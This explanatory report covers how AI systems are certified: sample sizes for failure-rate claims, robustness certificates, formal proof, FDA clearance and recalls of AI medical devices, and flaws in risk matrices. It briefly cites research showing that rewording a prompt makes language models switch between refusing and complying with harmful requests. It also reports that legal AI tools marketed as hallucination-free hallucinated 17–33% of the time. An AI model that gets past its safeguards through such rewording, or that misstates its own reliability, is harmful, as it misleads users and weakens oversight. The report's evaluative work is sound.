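For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred tests without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure. The "95%" describes the reliability of the method, meaning that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass all 2,995 tests at most 5% of the time.

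| Claim: failure rate below | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

A single failure thus raises the number of tests needed by more than half, from 2,995 to 4,742. The tester should decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Otherwise, a tester who planned 2,995 tests and saw one failure might run another 1,747 and pass the system if it didn't fail again. This gives the system two chances to pass, so if its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that it passes wrongly rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

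Systems that meet the requirement often fail such a test too. One that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without an error. To pass reliably, a provider needs either a system with an error rate far below the claimed one or a much longer test that allows some failures.

Disproving a claim about an error rate takes far less work than proving it. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that leading legal AI tools had hallucination rates of 17–33%, including those marketed as "hallucination-free". At the 17% rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination.

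### Proving the claim for every group

An overall error rate can hide that a system hardly works for one group. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that checks metal parts for scratches, where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the tester draws parts at random, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester takes equal numbers of both colours, 80% overall accuracy means that the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider states how it chose the test cases.

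To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of ten groups, a tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure from each group, or 29,950 in total. This assumes that the tester can pick equal numbers from each group. With random sampling, the total depends on the smallest group. If that group is users over 70, who make up 2% of all users, the tester needs about 150,000 cases to include 2,995 of them. The emotion study probably used 57 faces, too few to show an error rate below 5% even if the model had classified every one correctly.

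Testing several groups also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can reach 40%. A standard remedy, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of groups. Each group then needs 5,296 clean tests instead of 2,995.

The correction is necessary if the certifier publishes a separate verdict for each group, but not if it certifies the system only when every group passes. Any group with an excessive failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly certifying the system is also at most 5%.

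All these calculations require independent tests, but test data are often not independent. One well-known model learned to detect pneumonia from 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its developers divided the images at random into training and validation sets, so many patients appeared in both. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the model memorised features of individual patients, and its performance fell when the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set. Repeated images of one person also mean that a test set provides less evidence than its size suggests. For example, a thousand X-rays of 300 patients provide less evidence than one X-ray from each of a thousand patients.

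### Driverless miles

In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. At the time, human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

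Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It has expanded since then, and its total may well have passed 275 million. But the cars covered those miles after their release, so the distance could not have served as evidence beforehand. A single fatal failure would also increase the required distance to about 435 million miles. The formula strictly applies only to an unchanging system, and Waymo has updated its software many times. Earlier miles are good evidence about the current version only if the updates did not introduce new faults.

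Testers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers after far fewer miles if they measure injuries and airbag deployments, which are more common than deaths. They must then also assume that a car that causes fewer minor crashes will cause fewer fatal ones.

### A certificate with a public failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate, with the pass mark set by a public authority. They object that laws such as the AI Act require risk to be acceptable without setting a numerical limit, so providers document their processes instead of proving a result.

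In the first stage, the authority fixes an acceptable failure probability and a "perturbation domain", which is the range of small variations that the system must handle, such as sensor noise, glare or a different wording of the same request. Levy and Perl regard the failure probability as a value judgement and compare it to a speed limit, with which society accepts a certain number of accidents for the sake of mobility. Setting the domain also requires technical knowledge of the conditions in which the system will work, and the choice can make a large difference to the result. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

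In the second stage, the developer tests the system with two programs, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped to develop. They work without access to the model's internal parameters:

1. RoMA takes an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies within the domain.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the highest confidence that any wrong answer receives.
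3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it transforms them mathematically and checks again.
4. From the mean and spread of the curve, it calculates how likely a random alteration is to push a wrong answer's score past the point of failure.
5. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

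The system passes if the upper bound on its failure probability is no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone who can run the system can repeat the test with the same limit and domain, and so challenge the certificate. After an update, the developer runs the test again. Having an authority set the limit would have removed the main weakness of the emotion recogniser's certificate, because the developers could not have chosen the 60% themselves. The method would not by itself have protected older people, because it does not address fairness. Levy and Perl point out that no major jurisdiction has yet begun to set such limits.

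An emergency braking system that uses a camera to recognise pedestrians illustrates the method. The example takes a limit of one failure per billion hours of operation from aviation and applies it to three kinds of disturbance combined: glare, which is frequent but brief; scratches on the lens, which are rarer but more likely to cause a failure; and electronic noise, which is always present. The probability of failure under each disturbance is multiplied by how often that disturbance occurs, and the three results must add up to no more than the limit.

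Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget permits one failure per billion hours of operation. Glare is present 5% of the time, and the system may fail 8 times per billion hours of glare, which uses 0.4 of the permitted failure. Scratches are present 1% of the time, and the system may fail 20 times per billion hours with scratches, which uses another 0.2. Noise accounts for the remaining 0.4. If the system exceeds the limit for glare, the developer knows to improve how it handles glare.

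The braking case describes a procedure and contains no measurements. Levy and Perl did not train a network, photograph pedestrians or calculate a bound. They call the case a proof of concept and leave a full trial to future work. They also write that it validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, but a description of a procedure cannot do that.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

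Testers who only count failures would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support a limit of one failure per billion hours, which would take a single car some 340,000 years. RoMA avoids this by assuming that confidence scores follow a normal curve. Suppose that the system's confidence in a wrong answer averages 8% over a thousand altered photographs, with a standard deviation of 7 points, and that the system fails if this confidence exceeds 50%. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, values that high occur about once in a billion cases, so a thousand photographs appear to establish a tiny failure rate.

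The conclusion depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. A thousand scores can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but they provide almost no evidence about events that occur once in a billion cases. If one alteration in 10,000 triggers an unusual weakness, a thousand samples will miss it about 90% of the time. The true failure rate would then be 100,000 times the certified rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and produce a false certificate.

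Earlier research compared RoMA with exact calculations on small networks and found that its estimates differed from the true values by less than one percentage point. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For language models with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, but the estimates were still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61% in one case. This is accurate enough to tell a system that is 94% robust from one that is 90% robust, but a limit of one in a billion requires a precision ten million times finer than one percentage point.

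When the scores are not normally distributed, the method gives no formal guarantee. The developer can then test every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or narrow the domain until the scores are normally distributed. Narrowing the domain is hard to reconcile with the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to fix the domain according to the conditions of use. For example, if glare makes the scores non-normal and the developer excludes it, the certificate is of little help to someone driving at sunset. Under the proposal, though, the certificate should identify any region it omits.

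The margin for sampling error is a separate difficulty. gRoMA calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of values within a known range but is very conservative. To support a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, when values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it requires about 1.5 million sampled inputs, even if none shows any risk of failure. Counting tests without a failure requires 2,995 tests for the same claim. Levy and Perl give one in a billion with 99% confidence as an example where developers can work out the sample size in advance. For that claim, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion inputs. If all the values lay within a range of one percentage point, it would still require 230 trillion.

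*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) reports a trial on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using a hundred images for each. Aeroplanes had the highest robustness score, 99.91%, and cats and ships the lowest, 99.52%. The permitted sampling error was five percentage points, so the true failure probability for aeroplanes could have been around 5%, which is 50 million times the limit in the braking example. The aeroplane images also all showed the Airbus A320, a type included in the network's training data. *gRoMA* stresses that the result for a category is valid only if the sample represents that category.

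The most serious gap is that RoMA starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. The network in the trial had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified about one unaltered image in sixteen, and none of those errors counted against its robustness score. In the braking example, Levy and Perl likewise sample only correctly classified images, so a pedestrian whom the system misses in perfect conditions would not affect the certificate. To limit the total failure rate, the authority would also need to test accuracy on unaltered images, and the 3/n rule would apply to that test too.

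The limit is also expressed per hour, while the programs measure probabilities per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If a single misread image caused a failure, the permitted probability of misreading an image would be around one in 100 trillion. A real braking system combines many images, so it can tolerate some errors, but errors tend to occur together because the same glare spoils a whole series of images. Levy and Perl do not explain how to convert one rate into the other.

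Engineers can also reach very low failure rates by combining independent systems. If a car has two braking systems and an accident requires both to fail in the same hour, each can be allowed to fail about once in 32,000 hours. Showing that a system meets this rate takes roughly 95,000 hours without a failure, or about 40 days for a fleet of a hundred cars. But this again assumes that the systems fail independently, and two networks trained on similar photographs may well miss the same pedestrian.

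### Formal proof

A statistical certificate bounds how often a system fails, while a formal proof can establish that it never fails within a defined set of inputs. For an image classifier, the usual property to prove is that no alteration up to a certain size changes the classification of a particular image. Software checks this by analysing the network's equations rather than by sampling alterations. If it finishes, it either proves the property or produces an alteration that changes the classification. Because the proof does not rely on sampling, it has no 5% chance of a pass by luck and does not assume a normal distribution.

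This matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. If one alteration in a billion fools a camera, random noise will almost never produce it, but an attacker can search for it. RoMA's certificate covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

Formal proof requires access to the network's parameters, which companies rarely grant, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. One of the best-known successes is with ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have 300 neurons each. The system's inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write down exactly which advice is wrong in which situation.

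Nobody can prove that a neural network detects pedestrians correctly, because no formula specifies which arrangements of pixels show one. A proof can establish that small changes to a given photograph don't change the network's output, but not that the network recognises people in photographs it has never processed. So even with a perfect proof method, testing on a sample of photographs would be the only way to estimate how often the system misses someone.

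The problem is even harder for generative models, because their inputs and outputs can be almost any text. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that the ability to guarantee the behaviour of such models "remains limited". They argue that no training procedure can anticipate every user, task and setting, and propose controllers that monitor a model's internal state and correct it while the model runs.

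## What regulatory clearance has shown about medical AI

Most AI certificates are too new to have a track record, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised AI medical devices since 1995 and publishes both the authorisations and the recalls that follow. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the number authorised at more than 1,600. The true number may be higher, since the FDA warns that its list of AI devices is not exhaustive.

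The FDA cleared nearly all these devices under section 510(k) of US device law. In this process, it compares a new device with an older one, so it directly judges how similar the two are and only indirectly how well the new one works.

### The 510(k) comparison

US law sorts medical devices into three classes according to how much regulation they need. A new device starts in class III, the strictest, as FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. The manufacturer can move it out of class III by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already legally on sale. The new device then takes on the predicate's class and obligations. In class II, which includes nearly all AI devices, these obligations can include performance standards and monitoring after sale.

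FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, sets out the legal test:

1. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, meaning the same general purpose.
2. The FDA compares the technology. If the design, materials, energy source and other features are not significantly different, the device qualifies.
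3. If they are different, the FDA asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device fails.
4. If it does not, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

If one program flags possible strokes on brain scans using hand-written rules and another does so using a neural network, the FDA might well ask the same questions about both, such as how many strokes they miss and how many false alarms they raise. An AI device can therefore trace its clearance back to a device that contains no AI.

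The law requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence, so it clears many devices on laboratory tests alone. The draft guidance lists four situations in which the FDA may need clinical data: the new device is for a different condition or patient group than the predicate, its technology is different, laboratory tests are not enough, or a new or increased risk has been found in the predicate. Even then, medical records or published studies of a comparable device may be enough, without a trial of the device itself.

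Like a European notified body, the FDA works mainly from the manufacturer's documents. According to an archived page from 2009, it bases its decision on the information submitted and does not inspect the factory before clearance. The process can be quick, as with Annalise Enterprise, software that helps radiologists decide which scans to read first. The FDA found it substantially equivalent 95 days after receiving the submission on 28 November 2025.

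A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, and small losses can add up along the chain. The fourth step does not require the new device's benefits and risks to be identical to the predicate's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program finds 90% of fractures, and that each successor works faster but has a detection rate one percentage point lower. The fifth successor finds 85%, even though the FDA may have had good reasons to clear each one. The FDA can interrupt such chains by barring devices from serving as predicates. According to its *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, it has barred 1,758 devices since 1976, most of them since 2012.

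### De Novo and premarket approval

A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can instead use De Novo for a new type of device with low to moderate risk, or premarket approval for a high-risk device. In both, the manufacturer has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) tallied the routes by which 691 AI devices reached the market up to July 2023.

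| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a predicate | The device is as safe and effective as the predicate | 668 (96.7%) |
| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, no predicate | The device is safe and effective, with suitable controls | 20 (2.9%) |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, under the most rigorous review | 3 (0.4%) |

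The De Novo group is small but important because each device in it can become a predicate for later ones. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes one example, a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans. The first manufacturer had to make an independent case for it, but later ones can use 510(k).

### What the public summaries omit

Lin and colleagues read the decision summaries, the public documents that present the evidence behind each authorisation. Many lack facts a hospital would need to judge a device.

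| Information | Summaries that include it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the condition whom the device detects) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it whom the device clears) | 22.0% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Performance for separate groups, such as women or older people | 8.7% |
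| Demographic make-up of the sample | 4.5% |
| Effects on patients, such as survival | 0.4% |

The median sample size was 300 patients among the summaries that gave one. If half of those patients had the disease and the device detected 134 of the 150, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. A group that made up a tenth of the sample would include only 15 patients with the disease. If the device detected 13 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

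Evidence missing from a public summary may still have been submitted to the FDA. The agency says that the average 510(k) submission has grown to more than 1,000 pages, so its reviewers see far more than the public does. Some devices, such as software that sharpens an image, have no sensitivity to report. Lin and colleagues accept that summaries may be incomplete, but they expect them to include most of the data on safety and effectiveness. The safest conclusion is that outsiders often cannot check whether the FDA's decision was sound.

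Among devices authorised from 2021 onwards, 19.3% of summaries included an assessment of bias, up from 2.5% for earlier devices. But the share that gave the results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

### Trials and benefit to patients

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every listed AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the devices' 510(k) summary pages, read the registry entries and searched for publications that mentioned the numbers. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a registered trial, and 12 had a linked publication. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Three trials mainly measured processes such as workflow, and three mainly measured outcomes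 that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

Of the 34 trials, nine had fewer than 100 participants, only nine reported results for any subgroup, and 32 were sponsored by industry. Abulibdeh and colleagues call all 34 prospective, meaning that researchers planned the study before collecting the data, but they list four as retrospective in their own table.

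The paper's title claims more than this search can establish. A summary written at clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that starts later or one that a hospital runs without the manufacturer. But outcome trials often have to come after release, because researchers need to observe the device in ordinary care. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered and unpublished studies and could not open every summary.

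Lin and colleagues' figures suggest that the search missed many studies. They searched by the names of devices and manufacturers, and found peer-reviewed research connected with 272 of their 691 devices. The summaries of 53 devices mentioned prospectively collected data, which is more than the 34 trials found in the later, much larger sample. The 2.5% is therefore the share of devices with a trial that outsiders can trace from the FDA's documents, and the share tested on patients is probably higher.

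The finding about patient outcomes is more robust. Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes reported in only three devices' summaries. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed nine out of ten outcome trials, only about 30 of the 1,357 devices (2%) would have had one.

How much it matters that a device lacks a trial of patient outcomes depends on what the device does. Nobody expects a trial showing that a thermometer saves lives, because doctors already know what to do with an accurate temperature. Much radiology software similarly measures an organ or improves an image. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with non-AI devices, which would help show whether AI devices are more likely to lack such trials.

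Accuracy is a poor guide to the benefit of software that changes which patients doctors see first. Harrison.ai has an FDA-cleared tool that looks for strokes on brain scans. The company reports a sensitivity of 89.2% on thin image slices and a specificity above 80%, according to AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage*. If a hospital scanned 1,000 patients and 50 had a stroke, the tool would flag about 45 of them. At 80% specificity, it would also flag 190 patients without one, so fewer than one in five alerts would be correct.

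The 45 patients benefit only if a doctor reads their scans sooner, they are treated earlier as a result, and the earlier treatment improves their recovery. In a hospital where a specialist already reads every brain scan within minutes, the tool may bring no benefit. The false alarms could even delay the five patients the tool missed by putting 190 healthy people ahead of them in the queue. A trial that compared patients' recovery with and without the tool would include all these effects, which an accuracy test does not measure.

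### Recalls in the first years

After release, the main public sign of a problem with a device is a recall, in which the manufacturer corrects the product or removes it from use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recall events affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 79 of the events (43.4%) occurred within a year of clearance.

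The 43% is the share of recall events that occurred in a device's first year, not the share of devices recalled in that year. About 97% of devices had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues count one event for every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a single fault in several models counts several times. A few products can also make up much of the total. In Lin and colleagues' smaller sample, one device accounted for 27 of 113 recalls.

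Recent devices also distort the figures, because a product cleared in 2023 has hardly had time for a late recall. Lee and colleagues' survival analysis corrects for this by following each device only for its time on the market. It found that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk therefore fell from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two and less than 1% a year after that. Recalls are still concentrated soon after clearance when time on the market is taken into account, which suggests that ordinary use quickly reveals faults that the review missed.

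### Clinical studies and the risk of recall

If better evidence before release led to safer products, devices with clinical studies should have fewer recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
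|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The recall rate is three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But the two groups may contain different kinds of product. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware could explain the whole gap only if about 57% of the devices without a study included it, compared with 5% of those with one. A split that extreme is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

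Ren and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounted for hardware, medical specialty and about 30 other factors. Devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that their estimated rate of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.69% with a study and 4.91% without one. The risk without a study was therefore about a third higher, whereas the raw figures had shown a threefold difference.

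Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information was associated with more recalls. They counted a factor as raising the risk if, under their model, its hazard ratio had at least an 80% probability of being above 1, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance that it was not.

The model may also understate the effect. It shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero to reduce the risk of treating noise as a pattern. It also adjusts for problems reported after release, such as people using a device in ways its manufacturer did not expect. If a clinical study would have revealed such a problem in time to fix it, this adjustment hides part of the study's benefit.

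Lee and colleagues got a stronger result, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was a listed company, but not for hardware. Listed companies accounted for 53% of the devices and 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. A more mundane explanation is that large listed companies make many of the scanners and other machines, which have more parts that can fail than software alone.

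Together, the two analyses make it likely that devices with published clinical evidence have somewhat fewer recalls. They do not establish that clinical studies reduce recalls, since manufacturers that run them may also be more careful in general.

### What a recall detects

A low recall rate can mean that a product is safe or that nobody has noticed its faults. People quickly notice when a scanner's locking mechanism jams, but if an algorithm and a radiologist both miss a small tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, and nobody may think to blame the software. Lin and colleagues found reports of only 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, for the 691 devices they studied, and they note that users are known to underreport. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's database of adverse events or in safety notices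 from 18 European countries.

Many recalls also have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues give one example of a recall for each of 40 devices. The problems include poor battery life, a probe handle that could crack and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. Only one example clearly describes software that missed too much disease. Software companies can also correct a bad algorithm with an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues count only if the company labels it a recall. This may be one reason standalone software has such a low recall rate.

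Recall rates for AI devices are difficult to compare with those for other devices. Lin and colleagues write that AI devices have lower recall rates than non-AI devices cleared through 510(k). However, they did not match the two groups by device age or type, and they rely on earlier publications about products such as surgical and implantable devices. One of these publications, Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, is a legal article defending the 510(k) route. Implants can break inside a patient, so it is not surprising that software that reads scans has a lower recall rate.

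Lee and colleagues, by contrast, write that the share of recalls that occur in the first year is about double that for all 510(k) devices. Both statements can be true, because one concerns how many devices are recalled and the other how soon. The FDA says that fewer than 2% of all 510(k) devices are recalled each year in the two more serious categories. AI devices exceed this rate in their first year and fall below it later, but the FDA's figure includes devices of every age and leaves out minor recalls.

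### Watson for Oncology

Abulibdeh and colleagues name two products that failed in use, Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. They write that hospitals abroad adopted Watson "after FDA clearance" and that its advice matched doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of gastric cancer cases in China. If this is correct, Watson is an example of a cleared product that performed badly.

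The claim about clearance appears to be wrong. *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?* (Luxton, 2019) explains that Watson needed no regulatory oversight because it counted as a management tool under doctors' control rather than a device. Some decision-support software has been exempt by law since 2016, but it is not obvious that Watson would qualify. According to the summary of the criteria in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, exempt software cannot make treatment recommendations.

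*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news outlet STAT published in Scientific American, reports that the Danish figure comes from an unpublished study and that the hospital decided not to buy Watson because of the result. In that case, local testing before purchase worked as it should.

Agreement with doctors also does not measure accuracy. Watson's recommendations reflected the preferences of specialists at one New York hospital, so a doctor elsewhere could disagree for good reasons, such as the cost of a drug. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review covering 26 studies of Watson, reports agreement ranging from 23% to 96%. Watson is a useful warning about products that escape review, but not evidence that FDA review failed.

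### What a clearance establishes

FDA clearance is good evidence that reviewers found a device about as accurate as its predicate in the tests they accepted. It does not guarantee a particular error rate, and three quarters of clearance summaries do not report sensitivity, so a hospital often has to ask the manufacturer for accuracy figures or run its own test.

A clearance is also weak evidence about the manufacturer's other products. In October 2025 Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, and the FDA refused in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the agency, holding a clearance may not show that a company is proficient even in the processes used to develop the cleared device. The FDA suggested pre-approved change plans instead. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI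 devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale.

The recall data show that manufacturers seldom have to correct a cleared device for a fault that someone has noticed and reported. They cannot show how much of this is due to the review, because all four studies include only devices that passed. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, opposed the petition on the grounds that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. This is plausible, and recall statistics would not capture that benefit. Testing the claim would require data on the devices that the FDA rejected and those that companies withdrew or never submitted.

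Clearance provides the least evidence about whether a device benefits patients. The FDA weighs probable benefits against probable risks, but under 510(k) it does so by comparing the device with its predicate. If nobody has shown that the predicate helps patients, equivalence to it doesn't show that the new device does. Almost all the devices on record are also narrow tools. Only two of the 691 devices Lin and colleagues studied used generative AI, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for advice on how to evaluate such products before and after sale.

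Abulibdeh and colleagues propose compulsory post-clearance trials that enroll at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to patients. That is too few patients for some purposes, since a trial needs about 6,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves note that the manufacturer might have replaced the software by the time a trial ends. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would suit AI better because the regulator could ask for evidence appropriate to each device, from a simple accuracy check for measuring software to a full outcome trial for a tool that sets the order in which doctors treat patients.

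## How a risk assessment reaches its verdict

A risk assessor has to start from possible failures, whereas an FDA reviewer can compare a new device with one already on sale. The AI Act prescribes the steps of a risk assessment but gives no scale for measuring risk, so the verdict depends heavily on the methods the assessor chooses.

### The steps in Article 9

Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system exists, repeating four steps as new information arrives:

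1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both for the intended purpose and for reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that monitoring after sale brings to light.
4. Adopt measures against the risks identified.

The measures must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, to a level the provider judges acceptable.

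A hazard is a source of harm, and a scenario is the series of events by which it harms someone. For the imaginary CV-ranking tool, the hazard is that long career gaps lower an applicant's score. In one scenario, a man who spent four years looking after his mother applies for a job he could do well, the tool ranks him 3,000th out of 10,000, and no recruiter opens his application. Writing out the scenario helps because a safeguard can interrupt it at any step. The provider could retrain the tool, recruiters could read every application with a gap, or the employer could let applicants ask for a review.

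Article 9 sets an order for such options. The provider must first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot remove, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The assessor in the earlier example went straight to a control by relying on recruiters. Under Article 9, the provider would first have to consider whether better training data could correct the ranking.

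Residual risk is often the hardest quantity to estimate. The tool would place about 30 suitable applicants with gaps below the line each year. If recruiters read all 500 applications with gaps and recognise four out of five suitable people, they recover 24 and miss 6. If they have time for only half the applications, they miss 18. The provider must settle on a figure before selling the tool, although the true figure depends on how busy each customer's recruiters are.

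Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, but it lets them choose the thresholds. The article covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. That probably excludes, for example, the risk to job seekers when every large employer in a town buys the same hiring tool.

### How a risk matrix can misrank risks

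Many assessors combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix. They sort each into a few bands, and the cell where the two bands meet gives the rating. In a simple version, each band scores 1, 2 or 3, and the rating is the product of the two scores.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| **Medium likelihood** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Low likelihood** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

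Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the assessor divides each scale into thirds. A hazard with likelihood 0.70 and severity 0.35 has high likelihood and medium severity, so it gets a 6. A second hazard, with 0.65 on both scales, is medium on both and gets a 4. Multiplying the original numbers gives 0.245 for the first hazard and 0.42 for the second, so the second is the larger risk despite its lower rating. The matrix ranks them in the wrong order because 0.70 and 0.65 are on opposite sides of a boundary, while 0.35 and 0.65 are in the same band.

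Such mistakes need not be common. If hazards were spread evenly across these two cells, a pair with one from each would be ranked in the wrong order about 8% of the time. But in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix gives many very different risks the same rating and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, sometimes fewer than one in ten. He also found that when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones unlikely, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

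A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, even with only two bands on each scale, divided at 0.5. Suppose that the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, and that risk is their product. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is low on both, so it is rated "low", and its risk is 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is high on one scale, so it is rated "medium", although its risk is only 0.065. Every "low" hazard in this group is a larger risk than every "medium" one, so an assessor who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random.

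The risks of general-purpose AI roughly follow this pattern. Chatbots constantly make small mistakes, while the disasters that worry their developers would be very rare. Many organisations use bands that each cover a factor of ten, which suits such a wide range better. Even with these bands, if the assessor adds the band numbers for likelihood and severity, a hazard that scores one point higher than another can pose almost ten times less risk.

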